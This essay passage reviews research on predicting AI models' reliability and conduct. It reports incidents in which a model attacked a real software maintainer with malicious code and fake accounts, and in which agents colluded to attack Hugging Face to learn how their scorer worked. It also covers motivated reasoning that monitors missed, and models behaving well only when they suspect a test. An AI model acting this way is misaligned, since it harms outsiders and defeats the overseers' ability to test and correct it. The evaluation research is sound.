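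The researchers had tested and revised the brand problem until GPT-4 struggled with it, and the experiment included no other problem of this kind. So the result shows that skilled people can accept an AI system's wrong answer in their own field, but not how often they will encounter such problems. The consultants also used an April 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model might choose the right brand.

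### Whether easy tasks are safe

A cautious user might give an AI system only easy tasks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this would work for 32 models, of which GPT-4 was the most advanced. They asked the models to add numbers, solve anagrams, answer questions about geography and science, and rearrange information such as a conference timetable. They scored each question's difficulty by how many people out of 100 would get it wrong, as estimated by participants. Unscrambling "efe" (fee) scored about 18 and "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements) about 97.

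People's sense of difficulty was a useful guide, because nearly all the models made more mistakes on questions that people thought harder. But the models still made mistakes on the easiest questions, and for most kinds of task they were not reliable at any level of difficulty. GPT-4 did better than its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, though it was almost perfect on easy science questions. A user could therefore tell which of two questions a model was more likely to get right, but could not count on either answer.

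Newer models' failures were also harder to notice. Early models often failed to produce a usable answer, so users could at least see that they shouldn't rely on them. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, and its wrong answers usually sounded plausible. In a second study, participants checked the models' answers and often accepted wrong ones. Participants were reliable only on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

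These results also come from old models. Zhou and colleagues did not test systems that use tools or reason at length before answering. Some of the models they discuss got 3,913 + 92 wrong, which a model with a calculator is unlikely to do. Most of their participants were not experts, and an expert might have caught more of the errors in science.

### Whether mistakes on easy tasks put people off

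Patients would soon stop trusting a surgeon who could not take a pulse. If people judge AI in the same way, they might see a system fail at an easy task and stop using it for harder work that it does well. This would be a harmful form of anthropocentric bias. Some earlier studies found that people rated a system as less accurate when it failed at something easy.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The computer set a random price, and they paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so they had no reason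 to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

People who had seen one mistake bid an average of 27 cents, those who had seen three bid 24, and those who had seen five bid 21. People who had seen mistakes on simple diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, and those who had seen them on complex diagrams bid 25. This difference was smaller than the researchers had expected and could easily be due to chance.

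The bids also suggest that people learned less from the tool's record than they could have. Someone who doesn't mind risk should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success, so the average bids correspond to chances of 54%, 48% and 42% when the tool had succeeded 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. A fall of 40 percentage points in the tool's success rate lowered people's apparent confidence by only 12 points. This may be partly because participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and doubted they could do it well.

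Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind if a tool fails in ways a human wouldn't, as long as they can clearly see where it fails. People aren't confused by a calculator that is far better than any person at sums but can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, the mistakes were all on the simplest or the most complex diagrams, so the pattern was easy to notice. Llama-2's mistakes about football players had no such obvious pattern, and people might react differently to a tool like that.

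### Expectations that are too optimistic

Users can also misjudge how much a system will help them even when its answers are right. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (May 2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues asked 401 people how long 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists and summarising an article, would take with and without AI. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, and the researchers counted only acceptable answers.

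People predicted how long tasks would take them without AI to within about three seconds on average. But they expected AI to save more than a minute per task, and the tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones. On one logic problem, people expected it to save over two minutes, but it made them nearly two minutes slower because they had to make sense of a long, technical answer. GPT-4o typically replied in three seconds, so people spent almost all of the time writing requests and working through the responses.

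Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time, since participants who used AI found the work less demanding even when it took just as long. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also cite a 2025 METR study in which experienced programmers expected AI to make them faster, but it made them 19% slower. Newer systems may save much more time than GPT-4o did, especially on long jobs, but users could still misjudge how much.

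People may be too optimistic about a chatbot's manner as well. In *Neural Transparency* (November 2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn had 80 people write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Participants predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy. The researchers compared these predictions with scores calculated from a small Llama model's activations after it had processed the instructions.

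People who predicted more of a trait in their chatbot generally got more of it, but their predictions were too high or too low on average for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected the chatbot to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree), than its scores indicated. One participant explicitly asked for truth and honesty, and the chatbot then gave false information.

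This is weaker evidence than the study of time savings. Karny and colleagues did not measure how the chatbots behaved in conversation, and their scores detected sycophancy only moderately well. They also acknowledge that the way they converted people's ratings may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

### Whether practice helps

Frequent use of AI does not seem to be enough to correct these expectations. In the study by Yu and colleagues, frequent users misjudged the time savings by about as much as everyone else. Training may not correct them either. The consultants who had learned how to write instructions for GPT-4 produced slightly better shoe ideas than those who used it without training, but fewer of them chose the right brand. The difference in brand choice may have been due to chance, but it gives no sign that the training taught them when to distrust the system.

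Information about a system can also raise people's trust in it without improving their judgement. Karny and colleagues showed some participants a chart of the traits their chatbot was likely to have. The chart made no measurable difference to the chatbots participants designed or to how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour. But participants who saw the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 among those who did not.

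None of these studies followed the same users for months, so they can't rule out that users' predictions slowly improve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic theory, gives a reason to expect any improvement to be slow. Checking an answer is informative mainly about similar tasks, and tasks can differ in so many ways that users need many checks to find out where a system is reliable. On this view, the people in Vafa's survey were sensible not to change their beliefs after most answers. Users also can't learn from mistakes they don't notice, and the participants in Zhou's study missed many.

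People cannot reliably find out what a system will get right by asking it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three leading families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning for this test, so a model that reasons first might give more accurate estimates.

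Practice should work best on a narrow, repeated task with easily checked answers. Someone who uses a model to extract dates from the same kind of contract every week, and checks the results against the originals, can learn its error rate on that task. Statistical methods can do something similar on a larger scale.

### Whether better models help

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so people who trust it will be right more often even if they are no better at judging it. They may not find it any easier to tell where the remaining mistakes are.

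Gans illustrates the difference with a bridge. The pillars are tasks the model has mastered, and the spans between them are gaps in its knowledge. Longer spans are more dangerous. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, users run into a model's weak spots more often than an average over its gaps would suggest.

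Doubling the number of pillars reduces the spans to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span underfoot to 3.4 metres. Someone who would accept an average of up to 6 metres was right to refuse before but should now cross. They would still walk 80% of the distance on the longer spans, without being able to see which those are. The theory assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. But developers have good reason to put more pillars where most people walk, so ordinary users would encounter long spans less often than Gans suggests.

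Some evidence suggests that success on one instruction is a better guide to success on similar ones when the model is stronger. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared models' ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also covered closely related versions of each instruction. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on the stricter one, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83% and 40%.

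Other evidence suggests that AI systems' abilities remain uneven. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, asked leading models from late 2025 to write a program for practising three simple chess endings. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but they usually filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the board but would at least have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues expected that newer models might soon fix this particular fault.

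An AI system's success also depends on the length of a task, measured by how long it would take a person. GPT-4 could complete half of software tasks that take four minutes, and Anthropic's Mythos could complete half of those that take 16 hours. Both succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks about a fifth as long, or roughly 48 seconds for GPT-4 and three hours for Mythos. Mythos would therefore fail about one in five three-hour tasks, even though a user who has seen it finish a 16-hour task might reasonably expect it to be dependable on them.

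As failures become rarer, users need to check more answers to find them. If a model fails at one task in ten, someone who checks 20 answers has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of seeing no mistakes. If it fails at one in a hundred, the chance is 82%. Most people who check 20 answers from the better model would therefore find no mistakes, and could easily conclude that it is safe for work where even a 1% error rate is too high.

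## Whether a model's conduct can be predicted

A user who checks 20 of a model's answers has 20 results to go on, but someone who wants to know whether the model will break a rule may have none, because the situation in which it might do so has not come up yet. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, writes in *Investigating models for misalignment* that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance is "a significantly harder scientific problem" than finding out what it can do. In July 2026, a model misbehaved during one of the institute's tests of ability.

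### The Mythos 5 incident

UK AISI tested how well several models could break into computer systems by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In ten of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off.

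In the worst case, Mythos 5 could not get into the network and turned to a software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise.

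If that was an honest mistake, the model acted much as a security specialist might after taking a stranger for an actor in a training exercise, and the specialist would stop on learning the truth. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model would stop too. They took the model's summary of its work from when it was about to submit the code, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access invented the responses. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

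After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the task, but it continued attacking just as often. With all 16 additions, it continued in every run. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. A user would normally put such an instruction in the request itself, where it might have had more effect.

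People also do things they know are wrong and make excuses for them. But someone who excuses an attack by saying that the victim isn't real has to keep believing it, or at least keep saying it. If the excuse fails, we would expect the person to stop, or to find another excuse and defend it when questioned. Mythos 5 often gave up the excuse when questioned and attacked anyway. Someone who predicted its behaviour by imagining a person in its place would have expected the new information to make some difference.

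The excuses look more familiar. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the world was fake, although the year was 2026. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training that rewards finished tasks may encourage it, though they had no access to details of the training.

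Someone who followed the persona selection model and thought of an AI assistant as a human-like character could therefore have recognised the way Mythos 5 argued, but would probably have been wrong about what would stop it.

Five of the six other models that the researchers compared with Mythos 5 also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would hurt real people. But the result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5 and two other Anthropic models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

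### The Hugging Face incident

In the same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

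Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automatic scorer worked. They had no need to steal the answers, because they had worked them out within hours of making contact. But many of them had accidentally received tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer reached by other means. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the answers the agents already had would have been enough.

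The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments to get information for the others, although this would probably ruin their own chances. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to do this, but the recruiting agents did look for volunteers with little left to lose.

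A mixture of training to score well and human-like loyalty could easily explain this in hindsight, but it could also have explained many other outcomes. One of the investigators was surprised by the incident and called it "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The explanation of the agents' motives is also uncertain because it rests largely on their written reasoning, in about 1,300 very long transcripts. The investigators analysed these mostly with AI tools they describe as often unreliable, and they could not question the main model involved.

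### Predicting actions from beliefs

A fairer test of any method for predicting behaviour is to make the predictions first and then compare them with what models do. The most familiar method is to infer what someone will do from what they believe and want. If Anna thinks it will rain and hates getting wet, she will probably take an umbrella.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether this works for language models. They used three kinds of problem: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, working out whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden enemy, and predicting which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each kind, every model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases. Some answers were probabilities and others were decisions, such as whether to test the patient or whether to accept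 a bet.

Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For decisions with a stated threshold, they used the formula:

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. τ is the probability above which the instructions make acting worthwhile, β is how sharply the model responds to being above or below that threshold, and α is any general leaning towards acting.

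For example, if missing a sick patient is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, a doctor should test whenever the chance of disease is above 1/3, which is odds of 0.5. Suppose a model's belief that the patient has the disease is 0.6, or odds of 1.5, which is three times the threshold odds, and α is 0. If β is 1, the odds that the model orders the test are 3 to 1, or 75%. If β is 4, the odds are 3⁴ = 81 to 1, or about 99%. An observer who knows the belief and the threshold can therefore predict the decision much more confidently when β is 4.

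The most capable models behaved more like the second one. A belief inferred from some of their answers correctly ordered pairs of their other answers about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, the formula still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation when the type of decision, the subject, or both were ones the researchers had not used to fit it.

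This is good evidence that a system need not become harder to predict as it becomes more intelligent. In these problems, a better model acts more like a textbook decision-maker. But the instructions specified what mattered and by how much. The hard part with Mythos 5 was predicting how much weight it would give a stranger's interests when they conflicted with finishing the task.

Mythos 5 did not act on what it said about the maintainer, although Smolin and Wilder's results might also suggest that a model that capable would. One possible reason is that beliefs can change during a task. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs shifted meaningfully as the models reasoned, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that the longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it said the maintainer was simulated. The belief a model states when asked directly may therefore not be the one it acts on many steps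 later.

### Asking a model about itself

Models would be much easier to predict if they could accurately describe their own tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models on nine sets of problems covering topics such as bias, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In one set, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and whether this varied between academic subjects. They then correlated the measured rates with various predictions, where 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 that they were no guide to it.

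| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes capable AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model describes itself after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes capable AI agents in general after seeing those questions | 0.28 |
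| Other models describe themselves after seeing those questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' answers seemed to contain some information about how AI systems behave in general but almost none about how each model differed from the others. Asking a model about "you" mainly made its answers more flattering. When the models had only a description of the situation, their estimated rates of harmful behaviour were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

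People flatter themselves too, but they can usually draw on memories that a stranger doesn't have. Giving a model the record of its own past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28. More advanced models were not measurably better at describing themselves. Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the model's behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

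This may partly explain why Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its behaviour. Its answer that attacking the maintainer would be harmful was a correct moral judgement, not a forecast of what it would do. A developer who asks a model whether it would attack a stranger, and gets the answer "no", has learned little about that model.

The best predictor in the table was the behaviour of other models. Its correlation was 0.89 for cheating on badly designed tests and 0.83 for which academic subjects would be hard for a model, but −0.09 on one of the tests of agents that have to follow a policy. Models differ most in such tasks, so knowing how AI systems usually behave helps least there.

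### Reading a model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning does not always give warning of misconduct. When the models in the replays went on with the attack, they explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A model can also conclude in its reasoning that a harmful action is harmless. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning justified it.

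In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained a second network to predict a model's behaviour from one example of its reasoning. Their method did not require the reasoning to be a true account of how the model reached its answer. The network predicted how likely the model was to repeat its answer if it ran again, and how much the answer would change if part of the question were missing.

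To get the training data, the researchers ran the model ten times on each question and, for the second kind of forecast, ten times on each shortened version. For example, if six of the nine other runs gave the same answer as the observed run, the correct forecast was 0.67. The second network started as a copy of the model whose answers it would forecast, and was then trained to make these forecasts.

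A predictor trained from a copy of the model to read its reasoning was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same reasoning without that training, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It did worse without the reasoning, or when its training started from random weights. The reasoning therefore contains clues about future behaviour that even very capable models miss when they read it.

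The method is promising, but the researchers tested it on only two small models answering questions about mathematics, logic and facts from Wikipedia. It is much easier to measure whether a model will repeat an answer than whether an agent will attack a stranger. The network also needed some further training before it worked on a new kind of question. Developers would need many examples of serious misconduct to forecast it this way, and the forecasts might still fail in cases unlike any of those examples.

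### Consistent and random misconduct

Even a perfect forecaster may only be able to give a probability, because a model can act differently each time it faces the same situation. Statisticians divide errors into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a bias, while one that is off by two kilos in either direction at random has variance. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

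The same division works for conduct. Score a run as 1 if the model breaks a rule and 0 if it does not, and suppose that it breaks the rule with probability q. The average squared error is q, which divides into:

q = q² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance, so variance is a fraction 1 − q of the total. When Mythos 5 had all 16 pieces of information, it attacked every time, so the error was all bias. When the summary also told it not to attack, q was 3/25 = 0.12, and 88% of the error was variance.

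The share of error that is variance can also change during a task. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 original runs, or 21%, so at the start of a run about 79% of the error was variance. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from partway through, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. By that point, only 17% of the error was variance. The two figures count slightly different things, but they suggest that misconduct that looks mostly random at the start of a task can become very likely a few hundred steps later. Someone watching a model work may therefore be able to forecast its conduct much better than someone deciding in advance whether to use it.

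A finding that models' errors are mostly variance would not necessarily conflict with Smolin and Wilder's results. They showed that strong models' answers to related questions are consistent with each other, but not that the answers are right. A model that always overestimated the risk of kidney disease could fit their formula perfectly. The problems they tested were also short. Over a long task, a model could make consistent decisions at each step and still reach very different outcomes on different runs because of one random choice early on.

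An erratic model may be no less dangerous than a consistent one. It may be less likely to carry out a long and harmful plan, but a single message sent to the wrong person can do damage even if the model would not send it again.

### From one situation to another

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test to see whether the July incident was a fluke. They had an AI system create 100 simulated security exercises, each with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

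| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going through with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
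| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

For Mythos 5, the incident was a good guide to what it would do in other exercises of this kind. It attacked most often in both the new exercises and the replays, while Opus 5.5 never attacked in either. But the models between these extremes were much less consistent. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays but attempted one in no more than 1% of runs in the new exercises. The replays began with an attack already under way and counted preparations for one, while in the new exercises each model had to start any attack itself. Anyone using one test to predict how these three models would behave in the other would have been badly wrong.

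GPT-5.5's score of zero is also less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for not going through with an attack, so it might attack if doing so were easier or it were more capable. Mythos 5.1's low score shows that conduct can change sharply between versions of a model, in this case for the better.

Blandfort and Pawar found a similar problem when they tried to predict a model's behaviour by watching it in made-up situations similar to the real test. This was the most expensive method they tried, but the average correlation was only 0.14. The correlation reached 0.56 on a set of scenarios about serious misconduct by agents, though, so well-chosen simulations can sometimes help predict the behaviour people worry about most.

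Rare misconduct, like rare mistakes, is hard to rule out, even when the test closely resembles real use. A model that breaks a rule in 0.6% of independent runs has about a 5% chance of completing 500 runs without a violation. GPT-5.5's clean record therefore can't rule out a rate of roughly one in 200, which would mean thousands of attacks in a million similar tasks. Testers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that happens once in 10,000 runs.

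GPT-5.5's 500 runs may be less informative than they appear, because they were five attempts at each of 100 exercises. If the exercise largely determines whether a model attacks, the repeats add little information, and 100 exercises without an attack can't rule out that the model would attack in as many as 3% of exercises of this kind. Testers would then do better to write 400 new exercises than to repeat the old ones.

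Developers can also search records of what their models have already done. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found no other case as serious as four that Anthropic already knew about. In those four, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests had been connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude acted against real targets. Correctly set up tests, however many, would not have shown what Claude would do when the description of its surroundings was false.

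### When a model suspects a test

Models can tell when they are being tested, and this can distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. The test can also hide a danger, because a model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would.

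Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test runs and always behaves well in those, but breaks the rules in 10% of the rest. The testers will see violations in only 2% of runs. If the model almost never suspects a test in ordinary use, its violation rate there will be close to 10%, five times the measured rate. More test runs won't correct this error, because they will only make the 2% estimate more precise.

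The new security exercises had both problems. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might be lower, or at least different, with real targets. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its conduct, though it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked. The newer Anthropic models suspected such a test much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

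More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026), published in April, describes a test set-up that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish from real use. But later models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not. Among the three OpenAI models in the security exercises, the newer ones were more likely to state that what they saw was fabricated.

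Models can also think they are in a simulation when they are not. OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of the internal use it examined, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, and Mythos 5 made the same mistake with a real maintainer. A model that misbehaves in a test and writes that nothing there is real might write the same about real people, so testers shouldn't dismiss the result. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test, since it will not always have that reason to behave well.
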